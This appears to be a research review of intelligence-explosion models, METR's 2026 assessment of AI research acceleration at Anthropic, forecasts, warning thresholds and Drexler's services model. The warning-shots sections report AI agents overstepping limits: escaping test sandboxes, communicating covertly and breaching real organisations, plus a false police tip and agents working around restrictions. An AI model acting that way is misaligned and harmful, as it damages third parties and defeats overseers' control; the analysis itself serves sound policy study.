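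Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, that λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas become *easier* to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

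They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they measured how much each company increased its compute per employee in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that cognitive labor can easily replace compute.

They then tried a second version that counts only experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding a million AI researchers without adding experiments would not speed up research.

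The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which nearly invalidates an estimate that depends on how companies responded to the price of such experiments. They say the second result could be badly wrong.

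Better algorithms would not remove this second kind of bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs in the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments might remove it. If results at a thousandth of full size carried over, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size test. But a fixed advantage is not enough for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a first step toward this, research in which AI sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would work.

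Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that internet text is growing too slowly to sustain the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn largely from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much AI research gives similarly quick feedback, but biology often doesn't, so automated AI research could speed itself up inside AI companies and still produce little elsewhere.

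### More researchers and better ones

In the standard model, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates progress in *efficiency*, how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, from progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

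An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed-up. Under the earlier formula for hard-to-automate work, the maximum is tenfold when AI can do 90% of the tasks. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others, and his central estimate of how far this is possible raises the maximum to about 370-fold. The speed-up is still limited unless AI keeps taking on new tasks. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks, which soon stops helping.

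Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at the leading laboratories grow 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he estimates returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, by comparing the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. The comparison implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. It assumes that long tasks are the hard ones and that METR's 96 tasks resemble AI research. The capability figure is therefore less reliable than the efficiency figure, but efficiency is the lower of the two in most simulations anyway.

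Across 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, an explosion occurred in 49%. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. If efficiency were initially growing 2.5-fold a year instead of sixfold, the case with an *r* of 1.5 would take 4.9 years instead of 2.5 to reach its tenfold speed-up. The simulations leave out chips for experiments, so the 49% is too high if the second version of Whitfill and Wu is correct.

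### The time round the loop

The equation assumes that each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, people or AIs must first design, train, test and deploy the next system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that efficiency can grow towards a vertical asymptote, becoming infinite on a definite date, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

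The gain can become infinite in a finite time only if generations keep getting shorter. If each generation took six months and squared the gain so far, efficiency would rise 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 10,000-fold, then 100-million-fold, but the gain would still be finite on any given date because only a finite number of generations would have passed. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. If each trip round the loop brings one doubling, the twentieth trip has to take only about 19 hours.

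Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computing power, but nobody knows how much either will help. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when each cycle of AI improving AI can't get any shorter.

He also points out that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, as when the rate of change of *A* is *A* × log *A*. The standard model can't produce such growth because it allows only powers of *A*, so everything above the threshold becomes infinite in finite time. The distinction matters more for theory than for preparation, because a thousandfold gain in a year would be just as hard to manage whether or not the curve had a vertical asymptote.

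### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI research has begun to speed itself up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

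METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

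When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its growth since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including newer unreleased models, however, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

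Anthropic's progress has very probably accelerated, at least on tasks with clear answers, which supplied much of the evidence. The cause is less certain. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had more influence in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

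The 2024 acceleration in the public capability index was about as large as the latest one and had a different cause. AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code as late as January 2025, so automation can hardly have been responsible. Epoch AI found that two separate trends fit the data best, one for reasoning models and a slower one for other models, which suggests that a new training method caused most of the acceleration. METR had to rule out another such method to attribute the latest acceleration to automation.

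Readers can't check whether it succeeded. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. The finding of acceleration rests partly on public scores, but the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else outside the company has seen. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed that analysis too.

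METR's findings also bear on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic might already have done so in July.

### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in three steps:

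1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise, labour has to increase by the square of that, four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, it may need to be about tenfold.

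Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would speed up research less, because they would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to her result.

Other estimates of the speed-up needed to double progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about fivefold, and cites an AI Futures Project model that implies about eightfold. In April, Anthropic put it at about fortyfold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it was then observing. By Anthropic's estimate, a twelvefold speed-up would not have doubled progress, so either that estimate was too high or the employees were understating how much AI helped them.

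Self-reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR had previously found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies a speed-up of more than twofold from coding agents alone, under every model he tried. If work other than coding were a strict bottleneck and had taken half of each researcher's time, nobody could have usefully written more than twice as much code. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he assumes that the new code is as valuable per line as the old. A reader of Kwa's note objected that making code easier to write lets people test more ideas without making good ones more common, which is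 hard to rule out by counting lines of code.

Even a real tenfold speed-up would not show that *r* is above 1. Ten times the labour raises the pace fourfold in the first case above. In the second, where λ is 0.4 and no explosion happens, it still raises the pace 2.5-fold before progress begins to slow. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with both a loop that sustains itself and one that doesn't. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace over the next year or two by more than the growth in compute can explain, which would distinguish it from one that fades.

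### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such evidence, using quite different measures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a study of the tasks that its staff give to agents. In October 2026, the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

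If researchers gave agents every task of this length and lost no time to failures, a 46% success rate would make the researchers about 1.9 times as fast at this kind of work, compared with 1.3 times in March. The real gain could be smaller, since someone has to notice the failures, or larger, since agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The success rate also depends on which tasks people choose to hand over. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress. On longer tasks, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

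Anthropic measured the share of its research that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Unlike OpenAI's study, this covers the whole research process. But Anthropic rated its own work and published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the automated categories are the ones that limit progress.

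The 26% figure is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up unless AI also greatly speeds up the rest of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach tenfold, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast with AI's help. They may be doing so, or the share may have risen considerably between August and October. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a curve that went back only five months when Anthropic published it.

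None of these percentages gives a value for *r*. To estimate *r*, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers. Tadepalli would start by measuring how quickly the leading models are becoming cheaper to run at a given level of ability. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

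## How much warning there will be

If AI is starting to speed up AI research, people have less time to react, so they need warning more. Warning could come from a forecast, a weaker system that shows what the next one will be able to do, or a harmful incident that stops short of catastrophe.

### Forecasts

AI researchers brought their forecasts forward by 12 years between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*. But when the 2023 question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

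The survey forecasts also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did arrive, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with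 a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

These dates look no earlier than the 2047 date from the survey three years before, but the two surveys asked different people about different things. The institute did ask the same panel one question more than once. Over nine months, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The superforecasters' ratings moved about twice as far.

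People who run AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* in October 2026. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to a November report on Digg. Legg's term means roughly the abilities of an ordinary person, a much lower standard than the panel's, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. Both men also have a commercial interest in the answer. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that company leaders see the next systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic. Its forecast is for slower progress than they predict, perhaps by only a few years.

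Recent short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. When the institute's survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, and experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR puts the doubling time for the 50% time horizon at 105 days. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would have passed eight hours before October 2026.

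Forecasters closer to the research also underestimated it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR estimated about 2 times. These misses are a reason to distrust confident claims that AGI is decades away, but they don't establish that it is close, because a model can beat a forecast on a benchmark and still lack whatever AGI requires.

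### The fire alarm argument

A forecast is easy to ignore while everyone else ignores it, so many people would rather wait for an unmistakable sign. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they would wait too long. He cited an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent signal for AGI.

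He also argued that experts could not be relied on to raise the alarm. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was probably impossible three years before he ran the first one.

The history of AI gives the argument some support. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has done all of these, and no general alarm followed. But each would have been a poor alarm. For example, anyone who acted on the 1997 chess result would have been decades early. A commenter on the forum MetaFilter made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's essay, that AI has been "ten years away" for longer than he has been alive.

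Worrying openly about AI also seems to have become socially acceptable without an alarm. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who warned that AI development was heading towards systems that build their own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* replied that the company was right to issue the warning and had understated the risks. Saying so was unlikely to embarrass anyone at either organisation. People still hold back because acting alone would put them at a disadvantage, and an alarm would do little to change that.

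One reader of the essay on LessWrong concluded that people must either build a working alarm or find a plan that doesn't need one. AI companies are trying to build such an alarm by writing safety thresholds into their policies in advance.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what used to take two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic also has to act before such a doubling happens if it expects one, which matters because a benchmark trend only shows up after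 the research behind it is finished.

Over four months in 2026, the company's position changed as follows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models that Anthropic's next risk report assessed |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that the threshold is not met, with less confidence than before |
| 26 October | Its share prospectus warns investors that it may notice a major acceleration only afterwards |
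| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its view that the July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met, because of what it expects from future models |

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one set of the report's figures. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at METR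 and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

The warning threshold had been defined in advance, but the best-informed people still couldn't agree on whether it had been crossed. We should expect such disagreement when a threshold is set on a noisy measure that rises gradually. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader told "less than 2" could not know how close it was. The declaration came 118 days after the July cut-off, which at twice the old pace is enough time for what used to be nearly eight months of progress.

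The declaration appeared in an amendment to a share prospectus, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement. It therefore did not reach everyone at once, as a fire alarm does. At this threshold, he writes, Anthropic plans to do security research, check alignment systematically and record all critical AI development. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

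Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted in August that if a model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did better than that by declaring the threshold met before its current models had clearly crossed it. The case still fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well, because the warning sign was ambiguous until late, few people saw it, and nobody had agreed on a response large enough to match it.

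### Warning shots

A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm and reveals the risk of something much worse. It changes behaviour only if somebody notices it, traces it to a cause that will grow as AI improves, and tells people who can act. Those people also need a remedy whose drawbacks they are willing to accept.

The incidents of 2026 met these conditions unevenly. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another were communicating, and about 700 took part in the attack. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that an OpenAI team had seen some of this communication in late May. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster,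 2026) recounts that the company opened a security investigation on 5 July, but the responders did not understand what the agents were doing. Hugging Face reported the intrusion about a week before OpenAI identified its own system as the cause.

The public learned of most incidents months after they happened. The dates below come mainly from Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*:

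| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies during a test | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| Agents, possibly OpenAI's, try to break into a Canadian archive's website | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 111 to 123 days |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
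| Anthropic's Claude sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
| Agents in tests by the UK's AISI target real people and organisations | 25 to 28 July | Early August | About a week |

Some of the delay arose because companies weren't checking for breaches. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff noticed nothing for weeks, and that Anthropic found three breaches of other organisations only when it went back through more than 141,000 test runs. Companies were also slow to disclose what they knew. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German wiki, which the company apparently knew about for months before anyone made it public. Google confirmed its breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked. A faster response is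 possible. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* notes that AISI published a 35-page report within a week of discovering the problem.

People also disagreed about the cause. Cris Thomas, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, blamed the staff who had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept going. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the incidents at level 2 on its scale for loss of control. Similar events at several organisations within a few months suggest more than one careless team, but they were not all independent. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in the Google and Meta cases, and the Meta case involved a fault that Anthropic had already reported. Carelessness let the agents out, but how far they got depended on their growing skill, which, unlike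 carelessness, is certain to increase.

### What the incidents changed

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company announced that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. It also extended automated monitoring to all training and testing in which capable models use tools, which takes about 20% of the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If staff can't determine within 30 minutes whether an alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the run. Much of this monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning doesn't always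 accurately describe what a model is doing.

In late September, after more disclosures, OpenAI announced a second pause, this time in training its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated that pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

Anthropic did not pause training. It argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

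Governments acted later. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach, and Canada began a review. In October CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had sent subpoenas to both companies. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both, perhaps within the month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act.

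The September and October disclosures show how little the first announcements covered. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September. The disclosures are not evidence that OpenAI's August safeguards failed, because the incidents with known dates happened before those safeguards were in place. The warning shots changed how companies contain and monitor their models within weeks, at real expense. But the two pauses lasted less than a month in total, and no leading company stopped.

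### Why gradual progress can still bring little warning

People who expect continuous progress count on seeing dangerous abilities first in weaker systems. That helps outsiders only if they can see those systems, but companies use their strongest models internally first. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach included an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, but that was already in heavy use inside the company and was better than its best public model at many internal tasks.

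Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited use by staff. OpenAI's pre-release tests had caught none of these failures, and the company suspended access to the model. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its processes for severe risks to released models, and to internal models only in some cases.

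Even the companies have trouble measuring how capable their models are. Anthropic was less sure of its August assessment partly because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. METR, which was already running short of hard tasks early in the year, has the same difficulty with public models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

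Usable warning time shrinks faster than progress accelerates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible precursor appears 12 months before a dangerous system. The company building the system takes one month to notice the precursor and three more to disclose it, which leaves everyone else eight months. If progress were twice as fast, the precursor would appear only six months ahead, and with the same delays, outsiders would have two months instead of eight.

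Companies also have a respectable reason to withhold evidence, which is that it could help rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. The terms of outside review also vary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of another part of the risk report. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

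### Disclosures that would lengthen the warning

Several kinds of disclosure would give outsiders more time without revealing research secrets. Companies could publish capability scores for any model in heavy internal use, as Anthropic has done for some of its unreleased models. When they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, they could publish their estimate, such as "1.97" instead of "less than 2", and its range. If a decision depends on what they expect to happen, they could publish those forecasts too. Where the details would help competitors, a regulator or legislature could read them in confidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version of METR's assessment.

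A deadline for reporting incidents would probably help soonest. OpenAI announced plans for a disclosure framework in September (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*), but a framework that a company writes for itself can let the company decide when to disclose. A deadline also has to come with a duty to search the records, or it rewards firms for not looking for incidents. In the example above, cutting the time to disclose from three months to one week would raise the usable warning at the faster pace from two months to nearly five.

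## Whether general agents or narrower services come first

Most such disclosures would describe one model at a time. That is appropriate if the danger comes from a single very capable system, but it could miss a danger from many limited systems working together.

### Superintelligence as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could become superhuman as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task for a client. He called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He thought most writing about superintelligence wrongly pictured a single mind with goals of its own.

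His main example was translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It might translate better with more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any person has. But developers would train it to translate well and efficiently, so it would have no computation to spare for anything else. A system can therefore have a great deal of knowledge about the world without trying to change it.

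In Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the ability to do new things would come from services that build other services. If a customer needed AI for a new kind of task, some services would interpret the request, others would design and train a system, and others would test it. Drexler said in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in AGI. Agents would still exist, but only as products for particular jobs.

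He also separated learning from competence. People learn as they work, but a company can train an AI system, freeze it and sell identical copies, then use the copies' combined experience to train the next version. As long as developers work this way, Yudkowsky's worry about an AI whose goals drift as it rewrites itself does not arise.

### Automating AI research without an agent

Many people expected a self-improving agent because an intelligence explosion seemed to need one. Drexler's reply runs roughly as follows:

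1. AI will gradually automate human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks.
2. These include designing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips. They depend on each other only loosely, and none requires every kind of ability.
3. Specialised tools can therefore take them over one by one, and each tool speeds up the development of the next.
4. An AI that could redesign itself would be good at AI development before it was good at seizing power. Its owners could use that skill to build separate products and test them, instead of sealing it inside one system that keeps changing.

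Drexler concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value", but he warned that people waiting for a self-improving agent might overlook an intelligence explosion that didn't need one. He also warned that good services would make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

The argument shows that automated research does not require an agent with lasting goals, but developers may still choose to build one. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI has so far taken over research one type of task at a time, much as Drexler expected, except that general-purpose models do most of this work instead of specialised tools.

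### Objections from Ngo, and Hanson's defence

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would probably come first but thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services would be hard to make safe individually and weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a single general system.

Ngo doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would probably be more efficient to build them once, in one system.

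He also expected services to turn into agents. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. The services may then merge into one system with an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Even without a merger, some overseer has to choose which services to use for each new task. The overseer needs a broad understanding of the world and has to follow long plans, so it might be the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. It would also be able to use all the other services.

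In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson mostly took Drexler's side. He compared the dispute to the old economic question of why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Firms tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars now reject Marx's prediction that a few giant firms would take over. Hanson expected the same pressures to keep AI services fairly small, and accused Drexler's critics of ignoring what people already knew about software and business.

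Hanson also quoted a more sympathetic critic, Peter McCluskey, who used the example of curing cancer. If people have to check every part of the plan, the cure might come hours or months later than if an agent did everything. McCluskey wasn't sure this delay would be enough to make people choose the agent, but he found the example unsettling.

### Why general models displaced specialised ones

Hanson's comparison leaves out the cost of learning, which turned out to favour large general systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written four years after Drexler's report, explains why. Developers now train a foundation model once on very broad data and then adapt it cheaply to many tasks. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, and a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task, the first task costs the same either way. But ten tasks cost $10 trillion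 separately and about $1 trillion with the general model. Automation could therefore spread from almost no tasks to almost all of them fairly quickly, rather than in the many small steps Hanson expected.

Drexler predicted that "substantially distinct" systems would, or easily could, do translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and hacking. By 2026 general language models could translate, prove theorems and hack. His prediction clearly failed, even allowing for the "easily could".

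Customers also want AI to act for them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Ethan Mollick described telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and was setting up regular tasks when Mollick told it to make only a demonstration. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought the plan was good but didn't find out whether the model could run the business. Still, few people would combine separate services for this if one request to a general agent might be enough.

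Drexler's supporters can point to other evidence. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services instead of a single independent agent. Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, notes that systems with several components now dominate and that most "agentic" products organise work on particular tasks. Specialised models are also still in use. A general model costs more to run, so a company that only needs translation may prefer a smaller one.

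| | Drexler's picture | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems behind different services | Substantially distinct | Mostly versions of a few general models |
| Learning | Separate from use | Still mostly separate |
| Goals | Limited to a task | Mostly limited to a task, though agents work for hours and sometimes exceed their instructions |
| AI research | Automated one task at a time | The same, but largely by general models |

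Drexler was wrong about how developers would divide AI into systems, but so far he has been closer to the truth about AI's goals. But the incidents of 2026 weaken his case that limited tasks keep AI safe. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, which is a limited task.

### Many agents acting as one

Ngo feared that an overseer would turn a set of services into an agent, but the services could also become one without an overseer. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call the result "patchwork AGI". In their example, an agent that has to produce a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. None of the four could have written the report alone. With enough agents and a good way of sharing out work, the group might do nearly everything people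 can.

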